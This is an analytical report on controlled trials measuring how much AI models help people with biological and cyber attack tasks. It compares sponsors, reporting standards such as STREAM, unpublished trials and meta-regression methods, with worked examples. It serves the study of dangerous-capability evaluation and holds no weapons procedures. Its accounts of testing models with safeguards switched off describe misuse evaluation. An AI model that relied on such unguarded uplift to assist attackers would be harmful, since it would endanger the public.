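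Differences in trial design can make sponsors look biased even when their interests didn't affect any result. Suppose AI doubles the success rate on written tasks and multiplies it by 1.2 in the laboratory, whoever runs the trial. If developers run four written trials and one laboratory trial, and other teams run one written and four laboratory trials, the average ratio of success with AI to success without it will be 1.84 for developers and 1.36 for the others.

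### What sponsors want to know

A developer usually wants to know whether one model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic includes two biological uplift trials of Claude Mythos Preview among the evaluations for its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It called the second judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

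Developers set these thresholds differently, so the same result could cross one company's threshold but not another's. The table below applies two of the rules to invented scores. Amazon's column covers only the required size of the gain, not the other conditions in its rule.

| Average without AI | Average with AI | Anthropic's 2025 threshold (a ratio of 2.8) | Amazon's minimum gain (a tenth of the scale) |
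|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | Below (1.6) | Above (15 points) |
| 2% | 8% | Above (4) | Below (6 points) |

Governments are more likely to ask which kinds of attackers AI helps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND's cyber trial because little was known about how AI-related risk is spread across attackers below expert level, according to Aguirre and colleagues. The trial therefore compared skill levels and offered a mixture of models, so it could not assess any single model.

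Non-profit and academic teams tend to look for findings that apply beyond one product. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether high benchmark scores translate into help in a real laboratory. They had time to run an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 and publish the results the following February, which would have been too late to inform a decision about releasing the models they tested.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 guidelines for such trials, compares existing definitions. RAND researchers have used the word for any increase in human performance from AI access, while AISI has tied it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next.

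### The trials by sponsor

The next table groups the main controlled trials by sponsor. "Grades" means scores that experts gave to written work.

| Sponsor | Trial | Safeguards | Participants | Task | Time | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, 2024 | On for students, off for experts | 50 biology experts, 50 students | Written answers | 5 hours | Grades |
| Developer | Anthropic, Claude 3 | On for one group, off for another | 30 people, by Gupta and colleagues' count | Biology questions | Unclear | Accuracy and speed |
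| Developer | Meta, 2024 | Unclear | 62 employees | Simulated cyberattacks | 1 hour with AI, 1 without | Phases completed |
| Developer | Anthropic, laboratory | Unclear | 8 people | Laboratory work | Unclear | Unclear |
| Developer | Anthropic, attack plans | Off | 8 to 10 contractors a group | Written plan | Up to 2 days | Grades |
| Developer | Anthropic, virology | Usually off | Biologists with PhD-level training | Written protocol | 2 to 4 days | Grades and critical failures |
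| Developer | Gupta and colleagues, Amazon | Unclear | 527 non-experts | Written plans | 6 hours, plus 4 for one group | Grades |
| Government | AISI, protocols | Unclear | Non-experts | Written protocol | Unclear | Feasible protocols |
| Government | Romero-Severson and colleagues, Los Alamos | Unclear | 10 employees | Laboratory work | About 3 days, with a second attempt | Stages completed |
| Government, through a non-profit | Aguirre and colleagues, RAND | On | 157 novices and technical users | Attack chains | 8 hours | Chains completed |
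| Non-profit | Mouton and colleagues, RAND | Probably on | 15 teams | Written plan | Up to 80 hours a person | Grades |
| Non-profit | Hong and colleagues, Active Site | Safety classifiers off | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 156 hours | Laboratory measurements |
| Company, non-profit and universities | Zhang and colleagues, Scale AI and SecureBio | On | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | 1.5 to 13 hours a task | Correct answers |

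Several features of the trials vary by sponsor. Four of the seven developer trials graded written work, compared with two of the other six, counting AISI's protocols. Written tasks suit a developer with little time before a release, but many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought tasks done only on a computer or on paper were highly dubious stand-ins for real threats.

Some combinations of sponsor and design are missing altogether, as the next table shows.

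| Design | Developers | Governments | Non-profits and mixed teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards removed | OpenAI's experts, several Anthropic trials | None listed | None, though Active Site's models had their classifiers off |
| Specialists working individually with AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | None | None |
| Laboratory work | Anthropic, with 8 people | Los Alamos, with 10 people | Active Site, with 153 people |
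| Several weeks of work | None listed | None listed | RAND's biology trial, Active Site |
| Cyberattacks | Meta | RAND for AISI | None |

These gaps matter because differences between sponsors' results may come from trial design. If the biologists in Anthropic's trial gain more from AI than the novices in Active Site's, the cause could be their training, the written task, the model's lack of safeguards or the company's influence. No independent team has tested biologists using a model without safeguards, so Anthropic's result has no direct comparison.

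Four of the seven developer trials come from Anthropic, so a pattern among them could mostly reflect how that one company tests its models. Developers' methods differ. Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Sponsors can conveniently recruit their own staff as participants, as Meta and Los Alamos both did. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI company employees may have more technical skill than many attackers, and that participants who know each other may share answers. Either problem could affect the result even if no one at the organisation wants a particular outcome.

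### Trials with more than one kind of sponsor

The three groups of trials overlap. AISI commissioned the cyber trial and RAND conducted it, and RAND states that its publications do not necessarily reflect its clients' views. Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, tested OpenAI's o1. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, ran its trial with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. No university working alone ran any of the trials in the table.

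Developers also bring in outsiders. Four of the Amazon paper's co-authors work at Nemesys Insights, and the people who wrote the plans and the experts who graded them were recruited externally. The model was given a false name, so participants could not tell which company had made it. This would have limited the effect of loyalty to Amazon or expectations about its products, although participants still knew they were using AI.

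Independent teams may need help from developers. Active Site tested models with their safety classifiers off, which only the three companies hosting the models could have arranged. Some commentary on trials is not independent either. Someone who helped run the Active Site trial wrote METR's post about it, and the trial's lead author co-wrote Paskov and colleagues' study of uplift methods. People who worked on a trial are well placed to explain its problems, but their favourable judgements carry less weight than those of outsiders.

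Labelling a trial "developer", "government" or "academic" is less informative than recording who paid for it, chose the task, supplied the model, graded the work and decided whether to publish. A developer that only supplied the model had less influence than one that could also have stopped publication.

### Trials missing from the public record

The best evidence on unpublished trials comes from Paskov and colleagues' interviews with practitioners in July and August 2025, which covered 16 studies. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the teams did not expect to publish the other three. Six of the 16 focused mainly on biology, and seven examined the potential for misuse by attackers. The three studies that the teams did not expect to publish could include anywhere from zero to three of the misuse studies.

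The true share of unpublished trials is probably higher. Paskov and colleagues began with researchers who had published studies and asked them to suggest other people, which made secret work harder to find. They contacted 53 experts and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. They think companies' confidentiality rules, rather than a lack of trials, explain why they interviewed so few company employees.

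Teams have several reasons not to publish, and these could bias the record in opposite directions:

- **Security:** a team may withhold a trial because it found a large effect and the details could help an attacker. The public record would then understate uplift.
- **Commercial interest:** a company may not want to reveal that its model is dangerous, or that it is less useful than a competitor's. The bias could go either way.
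- **Confidentiality:** a contract may prevent publication whatever the result. This would make a pooled estimate less precise without necessarily biasing it.

One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can use their contracts to secure the right to publish. Whether a developer agrees may depend on how much the researchers need its money or its models.

Three missing trials can noticeably change an average. Suppose 13 known trials have an average odds ratio of 1.5, and each of the 16 trials counts equally. If the three missing trials all had odds ratios of 4, including them would raise the average to 1.8. If AI made no difference in any of them, the average would fall to 1.4. (These are geometric averages.)

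Analysts who build datasets from summaries of earlier studies can also count a trial twice. Gupta and colleagues, for example, attribute Zhang and colleagues' trial to "Arora et al." in their table of earlier studies, and they describe RAND's 2024 biology trial in their text as if it were two studies.

### What published reports leave out

One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often do not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something complex. Without these details, published results are of limited use because analysts cannot compare time limits or tasks across trials.

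McCaslin and colleagues designed their reporting standard, STREAM, to solve this problem for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover how a test relates to real threats, how it was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how that performance compares with a baseline such as human experts' scores, and how the results were interpreted. A report can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all. STREAM assesses only reporting, so a badly designed test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

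The standard asks developers to state which scores would suggest that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, whether they chose those scores before testing, and what evidence would have led them to a different conclusion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report.

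*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what would have changed the conclusion.

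Leaving out a harder version of a test or a human baseline can hide differences between models, or between models and experts. OpenAI's report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a virology test in which models chose one answer from a list. When SecureBio later used a harder version that required models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Adding human scores showed that the model beat experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on three more, although on one test the experts had faced a harder version.

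The three authors had all helped write STREAM, but they reduced the risk of bias by rating most evaluations independently and inviting the companies to challenge their judgements. They chose companies whose reports were unusually detailed, so the average report at the time was probably worse. Their review covers only the spring of 2025, and they had the impression that reporting was improving.

Neither STREAM's criteria nor this review covers uplift trials, and McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary advice on them, in an appendix. They recommend reporting how researchers chose the task and recruited participants, how large an effect the trial could detect, how participants learned to use AI, which safeguards were on, and how the team prevented cheating. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* was written partly to fill this gap. It lists model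 versions, prompts, interfaces and departures from the original plan among the details that trials often leave out.

Secrecy justifies only some of these omissions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says evaluators may need to withhold dangerous data, methods that would help attackers, and test questions that could leak into a model's training. These reasons would not normally apply to the number of participants, their education or the time limit, which readers need to compare trials.

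### Why a funnel plot would not help

Medical researchers often look for missing trials with a funnel plot, a chart of each trial's effect against its precision. Small trials should scatter widely and evenly around the average, and large ones should lie close to it. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, one side of the funnel will be emptier. Related tests measure this asymmetry or estimate what the average would be with the missing trials included.

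Analysts generally want at least ten trials before using these methods. Only four of the biological results discussed so far have an odds ratio and a margin of error that could go on the chart:

| Result | Odds ratio | Standard error of the log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, questions and computer tasks | 4.16 | 0.24 |
| AISI, written protocols | 4.7 | 0.26 |
| Hong and colleagues, core laboratory sequence | 0.78 | 0.69 |
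| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory procedure | 6 | 1.44 |

The two precise results come from written and computer tasks, and the two imprecise ones come from laboratories, so any asymmetry could reflect the difference in tasks rather than missing trials. Odds ratios can also be related to their standard errors even if every trial is published, because when few people succeed, the same small counts determine both.

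Funnel plots are also designed to reveal missing small trials with weak results, whereas a government might withhold a large trial because its result was alarming. A register would be more useful. If teams recorded each trial before it began, without describing sensitive tasks, outsiders could at least count how many were never published. An independent body could confirm the number of trials that must stay secret.

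### Interest or better elicitation

Developers' estimates of uplift are not consistently larger than other groups' estimates. The two highest odds ratios from sizeable trials are 4.16, from Scale AI's partnership with SecureBio, and 4.7, from AISI. OpenAI and Meta found no significant gains, and Amazon found no material uplift in biology. The large developer estimates come mainly from Anthropic's written trials, where measured uplift was much higher than in the independent trials at Active Site and RAND.

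A company's interests could explain some of that gap, but they don't predict a consistent direction of bias. A large estimate advertises a powerful model and may support the company's case for safety rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow. A small estimate can be just as valuable because it allows a company to release a model without expensive protections. Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' reports did not support their earlier claims that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Four leading companies later said their most powerful models might have such abilities.

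The other explanation is better elicitation. Developers can remove safeguards, provide their newest research tools and draw on their knowledge of the model to advise participants on how to use it. If Anthropic got more out of its models in these ways, its estimates could be higher without being exaggerated.

The tests below could help to separate the explanations for a developer's high estimate.

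| Test | If interest inflated the estimate | If better elicitation raised it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside team repeats the trial with the same model, tools and training | Uplift falls | Uplift stays about the same |
| Outside experts regrade the original plans without knowing who used AI | The gap between the arms shrinks | The gap stays about the same |
| An outside team randomly gives some participants the developer's tools and training, and others only the basic model | The tools and training make little difference | The tools and training raise uplift |

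Regrading would be the cheapest check because it needs no new participants, but it would detect only biased grading. A developer could also have chosen a task on which its model was unusually helpful. To test for that, the outside team would have to choose a new task of similar difficulty before seeing how the model performed on it.

Outsiders would also have reason to suspect that companies were adjusting their trials or analyses if many more results landed just below the companies' thresholds than just above them. Anthropic's ratios for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 both fell below the levels it had set in advance, but two results are far too few to show such a pattern, and Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Opus 4 anyway.

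## How meta-regression works and what it can do with these trials

Meta-regression is the standard method for trying to separate the effects of features that vary together across trials, such as the sponsor, the task and the participants. It treats each trial as one data point and estimates how the result varies with each feature while the others stay fixed. But it needs many trials with comparable results, and only five of the biological and cyber trials described so far have results that can be made comparable, one of them only through a rough conversion.

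### The model

With one feature, the model is:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the effect observed in trial i, usually a log odds ratio, and xᵢ is the value of the feature in that trial, such as 1 for laboratory work and 0 for written or computer tasks. The intercept, β₀, is the average effect in trials where the feature is 0. The coefficient, β₁, is the average effect in trials where the feature is 1 minus β₀. A coefficient of −0.69 would mean that laboratory trials have, on average, half the odds ratio of the others. Each additional feature adds its own x and coefficient.

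The term uᵢ is the amount by which a trial's true effect differs from what its features predict. Its variance, τ², now covers only the differences that the features don't explain. The last term, eᵢ, is sampling error, and its variance is the square of the trial's standard error.

The model treats each trial's sampling variance as known, although analysts have to estimate it from that trial's results. This does little harm in a large trial but can matter in a very small one. In the ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, one more first-attempt success in the control arm would have cut the odds ratio from 6 to 2.25 and the standard error from 1.44 to 1.29.

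A simpler version of the model leaves out uᵢ and so assumes that the chosen features explain every real difference between trials. In its 2010 training slides, Cochrane calls this assumption generally unwarranted and warns that the simpler version can be seriously misleading when trials differ in other ways.

### How analysts estimate it

Each trial's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its sampling variance and τ². If τ² is 0, a trial with a standard error of 0.24 has about 35 times the weight of one with a standard error of 1.44. If τ² is 0.49, the more precise trial has less than five times the weight, because even a perfectly precise trial would then measure only one of many true effects.

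The weights depend on τ², but τ² depends on how far the trials lie from the fitted line, which depends on the weights. Software therefore starts with a guess for τ², calculates the weights, fits the coefficients, updates τ² and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The usual updating method is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to underestimate τ² because it treats the fitted coefficients as if they were known exactly. REML corrects for this, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects a sample variance.

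*Meta-regression* software also needs to allow for uncertainty in τ² itself. *Meta-regression in Stata* (2008) describes a program that offers REML together with a correction by Knapp and Hartung. The correction calculates

q = Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (k − p)

where ŷᵢ is the effect the model predicts for trial i, k is the number of trials and p is the number of coefficients, including the intercept. Analysts multiply each coefficient's standard error by the square root of q. They then replace the familiar 1.96 in the confidence interval with a larger value from the t distribution, which is 3.18 when k − p is 3. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, recommend a closely related correction for ordinary meta-analysis, especially when studies are few.

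Permutation tests are another safeguard. As software documentation on Quantargo explains, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the features among the trials and refits the model. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Higgins and Thompson (2004) recommend using this test before claiming a significant relationship, because standard methods produce far too many false positives when there are few studies, many features and varying true effects.

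Finally, analysts often report the share of variance that the features explain:

Variance explained = (τ² without the features − τ² with them) / τ² without the features

If τ² falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the features are added to the model, they explain 75% of the estimated variance in true effects between trials. This percentage excludes variance from sampling error.

### Which trials can go in

Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies beside their own, with sample sizes, designs and findings, but do not pool them. Pooling would be hard. The list includes a classroom exercise with no controlled estimate and a study in which three experts scored a model's answers to 120 prompts, and neither provides the kind of effect estimate that pooling requires. Several of the proper trials also lack a standard error.

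| Trial | Relevant published figures | Use in a regression of log odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Odds ratio and interval | Direct |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), protocols | Odds ratio and interval | Direct |
| Hong and colleagues | Successes in each arm | Direct |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Successes in each arm | Direct |
| RAND, biology | Difference in grades, p-value, number of teams | After conversion |
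| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Average scores, with a margin of unclear meaning | Needs standard deviations |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology | Differences in grades, and which were significant | Needs standard deviations |
| Aguirre and colleagues, cyber | Gains in percentage points | Needs completion rates in each arm |

The result of RAND's biology trial can be converted to an approximate log odds ratio. The difference between teams with and without AI was −0.22 points, with a standard error of about 0.46 points, calculated from the p-value. Eight main teams had AI and four did not, so this standard error corresponds to a standard deviation between teams of about 0.74 points. Dividing −0.22 by 0.74 gives a standardised difference of −0.30. Multiplying that by π/√3, or about 1.81, gives a log odds ratio of about −0.54, with a standard error of 1.12.

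The resulting odds ratio is 0.59, with an interval from about 0.07 to 5.2. The conversion assumes that grades follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution with the same spread in both arms, and that "success" means exceeding some fixed grade. It also treats differences between teams like differences between individuals. Averaging over a team's members usually reduces the spread, so the same gain would look larger in a trial of teams.

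Converting between risk ratios and risk differences is easy if the control arm's success rate is available. Without that rate, the conversion is guesswork, as it is for the novices' gain on RAND's easiest cyber chain.

When a trial has several endpoints, a meta-regression has to account for their coming from the same people. Treating Active Site's five tasks as five trials would count each participant five times. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production. If the estimated effects on all five tasks were equally precise and every pair had that correlation, averaging them would give as much information as 1.9 independent results.

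When a trial reports several endpoints, an analyst can choose one before seeing the results, average them while allowing for their correlation, or fit a model with separate levels for endpoints and trials. Choosing one is simplest but discards information. The other two methods need correlations that trial reports rarely give, although analysts can calculate them if a team shares individual results.

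The same problem arises when two treatment arms share a control arm, as the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 groups did in Anthropic's trial. If the control group happens to do badly, both models look better. With three equally sized and equally variable groups, the two effect estimates have a correlation of 0.5. Ignoring this correlation would make the standard error of the average effect about 18% too small.

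Two of the biology results from Gupta and colleagues share data. The first compares plans written from scratch by 49 people who used AI and 90 who did not. Half of those 90 later revised their plans with AI, and the second result uses their original plans as its baseline. A regression should therefore not treat the two results as if they came from separate trials.

### An illustration with five trials

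The example below illustrates the method and should not be used as an estimate of how much laboratory work reduces uplift. Its only feature is whether participants worked in a laboratory. Model date would be harder to use, because participants in both large biology trials of February 2026 gained access to newer models partway through. The example uses the main endpoint for Active Site and the first attempt for Los Alamos.

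| Trial | Laboratory | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Weight if τ² = 0 | Weight if τ² = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | 1.43 | 0.24 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| AISI, protocols | No | 1.55 | 0.26 | 14.3 | 1.8 |
| RAND, biology (converted) | No | −0.54 | 1.12 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | −0.25 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Yes | 1.79 | 1.44 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

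Without the laboratory feature, REML estimates a τ² of 0.49. Adding the feature reduces it to 0, so the final model uses the weights in the second-to-last column. The weighted average for the written and computer trials is 1.43, an odds ratio of 4.2. For the laboratory trials it is 0.13, an odds ratio of 1.1. Because the feature is yes-or-no, its coefficient is the difference between these averages, −1.30, which means that the laboratory odds ratio is about 0.27 times the other one.

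The two groups have total weights of 31.8 and 2.6, so the coefficient's standard error is the square root of 1/31.8 + 1/2.6, or 0.65. An analyst who used the normal distribution would report an interval from −2.57 to −0.03 and a p-value of 0.045, and the result would look statistically significant.

That conclusion no longer holds under the Knapp-Hartung correction. Here q is 1.64, which raises the standard error to 0.83. With three residual degrees of freedom, the interval runs from −3.94 to 1.34, and the p-value rises to 0.22. The odds ratio in laboratory trials could therefore be anywhere from one-fiftieth to nearly four times that in the other trials.

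A permutation test cannot produce a significant result with these five trials. There are only ten ways to choose which two are the laboratory trials, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. For a yes-or-no feature, an analyst would need at least seven trials to get a p-value below 0.05.

The fall in τ² from 0.49 to 0 means that the laboratory feature "explains" 100% of the variance between trials, even though the data are compatible with the feature having no effect. With the simpler formula based on Cochran's Q, τ² falls from 0.25 to 0.11, and the feature explains 55%. With this few trials, the share of variance explained is too unstable to report without a strong warning.

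### Dropping one trial at a time

The next table repeats the regression after removing each trial in turn. All the intervals use the Knapp-Hartung correction.

| Trial removed | Coefficient | 95% interval | Residual τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.30 | −3.94 to 1.34 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | −0.38 | −6.41 to 5.65 | 1.26 |
| AISI, protocols | −0.35 | −6.13 to 5.44 | 1.11 |
| RAND, biology | −1.35 | −3.96 to 1.25 | 0 |
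| Hong and colleagues | 0.36 | −7.68 to 8.40 | 0 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | −1.68 | −5.63 to 2.26 | 0 |

Without Active Site's trial, the coefficient changes sign, and laboratory work appears to go with slightly more uplift. The only laboratory evidence left is then the Los Alamos pilot, which had ten participants. The apparent effect of laboratory work in the full example therefore depends on a single trial, Active Site's, in which nine people finished the core sequence.

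Removing either of the two precise trials, Zhang and colleagues' or AISI's, moves the coefficient most of the way to zero. The residual τ² was 0 largely because their odds ratios, 4.16 and 4.7, are so close. With only one of them in the data, the main comparison among written tasks is between a trial with a large gain and RAND's, which had a small loss. REML then attributes much of the disagreement to real differences between trials, which makes the weights more equal and so shifts the coefficient.

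The coefficient also depends on the choice of endpoint. Replacing Active Site's main endpoint with its cell-culture result moves the coefficient from −1.30 to −0.79, which raises the laboratory odds ratio from 0.27 to 0.46 times the other odds ratio. An analyst who tried every endpoint could get quite different coefficients from the same trials and report the most striking one.

### How quickly the data run out

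Each added feature uses up a degree of freedom. A regression on ten trials with five features and an intercept has four left (10 − 6). The multiplier for a 95% interval is then 2.78 instead of 1.96, which makes the interval 42% wider even if the standard error stays the same. With nine features, the regression would normally pass exactly through every point, so it would appear to explain all the differences between trials but have no degrees of freedom left to estimate its error.

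The Cochrane Handbook, as reported by Brini and Leung, suggests at least ten studies for each feature in a meta-regression. By that rule, separating the effects of task, participants, AI model, safeguards, time limit, control-group resources and sponsor would take at least 70 trials. The rule is only a rough guide, and meeting it would not ensure a precise result. Higgins and colleagues suggest that guidelines may need to discourage meta-regression unless many studies are available, because cautious interpretation may not prevent enough false findings.

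Testing features one at a time avoids the shortage of degrees of freedom but makes false findings more likely. If none of six features has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Trying each feature with two different endpoints could raise this to as much as 46% if all 12 tests were independent. An analyst could require a p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.8%, for each of the six tests, but would then miss more real effects.

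Thompson and Higgins (2002) call data dredging the main pitfall of meta-regression and argue that analysts can avoid it only by choosing the features in advance. It is too late to do this properly for the published uplift trials, because anyone who now chooses laboratory work as a feature probably knows how the laboratory and written trials turned out. Higgins and colleagues note that in reviews generally, choosing features "in advance" has no clear meaning when the studies already exist. An analyst could still register a list of features now and test it only on trials published later.

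Meta-regression cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together, and no significance test can solve this problem. In the five-trial example, both laboratory trials used physical measurements to decide who had succeeded, and none of the others did. If "physical measurement" were added as a second feature, it would have the same value as "laboratory" in every trial. The data would determine only that the two coefficients add up to −1.30. They could be −1.30 and 0, 0 and −1.30, or even 3 and −4.30, and the model would fit equally well.

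Features that usually occur together are less of a problem, but they still make the estimates much less precise. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or 5.3, times what it would be if they were unrelated, and its standard error is 2.3 times as large. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of similar trials, an analyst would need more than five times as many trials to make up for the correlation. A few trials with unusual combinations of features, such as a short laboratory trial or a month-long written one, would help far more than repeats of existing designs.

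Larger trials cannot fully replace a larger number of trials. Suppose half the trials have a feature that doubles the odds ratio, and τ is 0.5. If each trial has a standard error of 0.5, an analyst needs about 33 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if every trial were so large that it had almost no sampling error, the analyst would still need more than 16, because true effects would still differ between trials and each trial would measure only one of them.

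### The trap in using the control group's success rate

The success rate without AI is an attractive feature to include because it measures how hard the task was and is available for most trials that count successes. But uplift is calculated from this same rate, so the two can appear strongly related even when no real relationship exists.

In the invented trials below, each arm has 50 people, and the true success rates are 20% without AI and 40% with it. The AI arm has 20 successes in every trial, while the number in the control arm varies by chance within an ordinary range.

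| Successes without AI | Control rate | Successes with AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 20 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 20% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 13 | 26% | 20 | 1.9 |

The three trials have the same true baseline and the same true effect, but AI seems to help most where people do worst without it. This is because a control arm that does poorly by chance both lowers the measured baseline and raises the measured uplift. The artefact also affects risk ratios and risk differences.

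On the log-odds scale, its size follows a simple formula. If the true effect is the same everywhere, a regression of the log odds ratio on the control arm's log odds has an expected slope of approximately:

−(sampling variance of the control log odds) / (that variance + variance of the true control log odds)

With 50 people and a true rate of 20%, the sampling variance is 0.125. If every trial has the same true baseline, the slope is −1. If true baselines also have a variance of 0.125, the slope is −0.5. The slope approaches zero only when the variance of true baselines is much larger than the sampling variance, as it might be across very different tasks.

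Active Site's main endpoint would be especially vulnerable to small changes in the number of finishers. If three people in the control arm had finished instead of five, the odds ratio would have been 1.33 instead of 0.78. If seven had finished, it would have been 0.54.

Analysts can avoid the artefact by modelling the true success rates in both arms together, with separate sampling errors, and then estimating how the true effect varies with the true baseline. This requires the counts from each arm and a reasonable number of trials. Analysts could also take the baseline from different people, such as participants in a pilot study who worked without AI. Errors in that baseline would no longer create a false relationship, though they would still make a real one harder to detect.

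### What shrinkage and prior beliefs can add

Shrinkage pulls estimates towards an average, and it pulls less precise estimates more strongly. In the five-trial example without the laboratory feature, the average odds ratio is 2.7. With a τ² of 0.49, the Los Alamos estimate would shrink from 6 to 3.1, while Zhang and colleagues' much more precise estimate would only move from 4.16 to 4.0. This is a sensible way to avoid overreacting to a tiny trial, as long as there is no reason to expect its true effect to be higher or lower than the others'.

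If the model includes the laboratory feature, the residual τ² is 0, so the Los Alamos estimate shrinks all the way to the laboratory average of 1.1. The estimated odds ratio for this trial can therefore be 6, 3.1 or 1.1, depending on which trials the analyst treats as similar.

The pooled model that Hong and colleagues fitted to their five tasks also uses shrinkage. They chose it from four models by comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. In the models that shared information across tasks, allowing for individual skill improved the prediction score substantially, from −362.7 to −309.0. In the models that allowed for individual skill, sharing information across tasks improved the score only slightly, from −310.8 to −309.0. The four models gave similar overall estimates of uplift but differed more on individual tasks. The data are therefore good evidence that some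 participants were more able than others, but little evidence about how similar AI's effects are across tasks.

A Bayesian meta-regression applies the same idea to its coefficients. The analyst states a prior, meaning a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and combines it with the estimates. The table below shows the results for the laboratory coefficient of −1.30, using normal priors centred on zero. For simplicity, the calculation uses the uncorrected standard error of 0.65 and treats τ² as known to be 0, so the intervals are too narrow.

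| Standard deviation of the prior | Coefficient after adding the data | 95% interval | Laboratory odds ratio relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.49 | −1.26 to 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 1 | −0.92 | −1.98 to 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −1.18 | −2.39 to 0.03 | 0.31 |

The estimated reduction in the odds ratio for laboratory work is about 40% with the narrowest, most sceptical prior and about 70% with the widest. A prior on τ also affects the result. With no prior on the coefficient, fixing τ at 0.5 instead of 0 changes the coefficient to −1.06 and its standard error to 0.84.

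Priors can keep estimates within a believable range when data are scarce. They can also produce an answer when two features, such as "laboratory" and "physical measurement", always occur together. With identical priors on both, a Bayesian model would divide their combined effect equally between them. That division would come entirely from the priors, and more trials with the same combination would never correct it.

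An informative prior would be more useful if it came from evidence outside these trials, such as randomised comparisons of written and practical tasks in medicine or engineering. The analyst would have to assume that the differences between written and practical tasks in those fields are similar to the differences in biology or cybersecurity. Publishing the results under several priors would let readers who doubt that assumption see how much the results depend on it.

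## Whether meta-regression explains the differences or only describes them

For now, meta-regression can only describe how uplift varies between these trials. A feature of a trial explains a difference in uplift if changing only that feature would change the uplift by the estimated amount. In the five-trial example, the laboratory coefficient was −1.30. If this coefficient explains the difference, then moving Zhang and colleagues' participants from working on a screen to working in a laboratory, with the same models, safeguards and time limits, would have cut their odds ratio from 4.16 to about 1.1.

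A coefficient has this meaning only if the trials with and without the feature are alike in every other way that affects uplift, or if the regression correctly adjusts for their differences. It must also be possible to change the feature by itself. Growing cells through three rounds takes longer than 90 minutes, so moving a short written task into a laboratory would also change the time limit.

Random assignment within trials doesn't solve this problem, no matter how many trials there are or how well each is run. Active Site randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI, but features such as a laboratory setting, novice participants and an eight-week limit were not assigned at random. Each research team chose a combination that suited its purpose. Brini and Leung therefore call comparisons between groups of trials observational, even when every trial is randomised.

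### How experts can seem to gain less than novices

Another problem is that a trial's average can hide how its participants differ. In the invented trials below, each with the same number of people, experts always gain 10 percentage points more from AI than novices do.

| Trial | Task | Share of experts | Novices' gain | Experts' gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 20% | 30 points | 40 points | 32 points |
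| B | Medium | 50% | 15 points | 25 points | 20 points |
| C | Hard | 80% | 0 points | 10 points | 8 points |

A meta-regression of the average gain on the share of experts fits these trials perfectly. The gain falls by 4 points for every 10-point rise in the share of experts, so the regression predicts a gain of 40 points for novices and none for experts. This prediction reflects aggregation bias, since the averages actually fall because teams whose trials included more experts set harder tasks. Adding difficulty to the regression would not separate the two effects, because difficulty rises in step with the share of experts in these trials.

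Pooling the three trials and comparing all novices with all experts also gives the wrong answer. Novices gain 21 points on average and experts gain 19. Experts seem to gain slightly less because most of them had the hard task, while most novices had the easy one.

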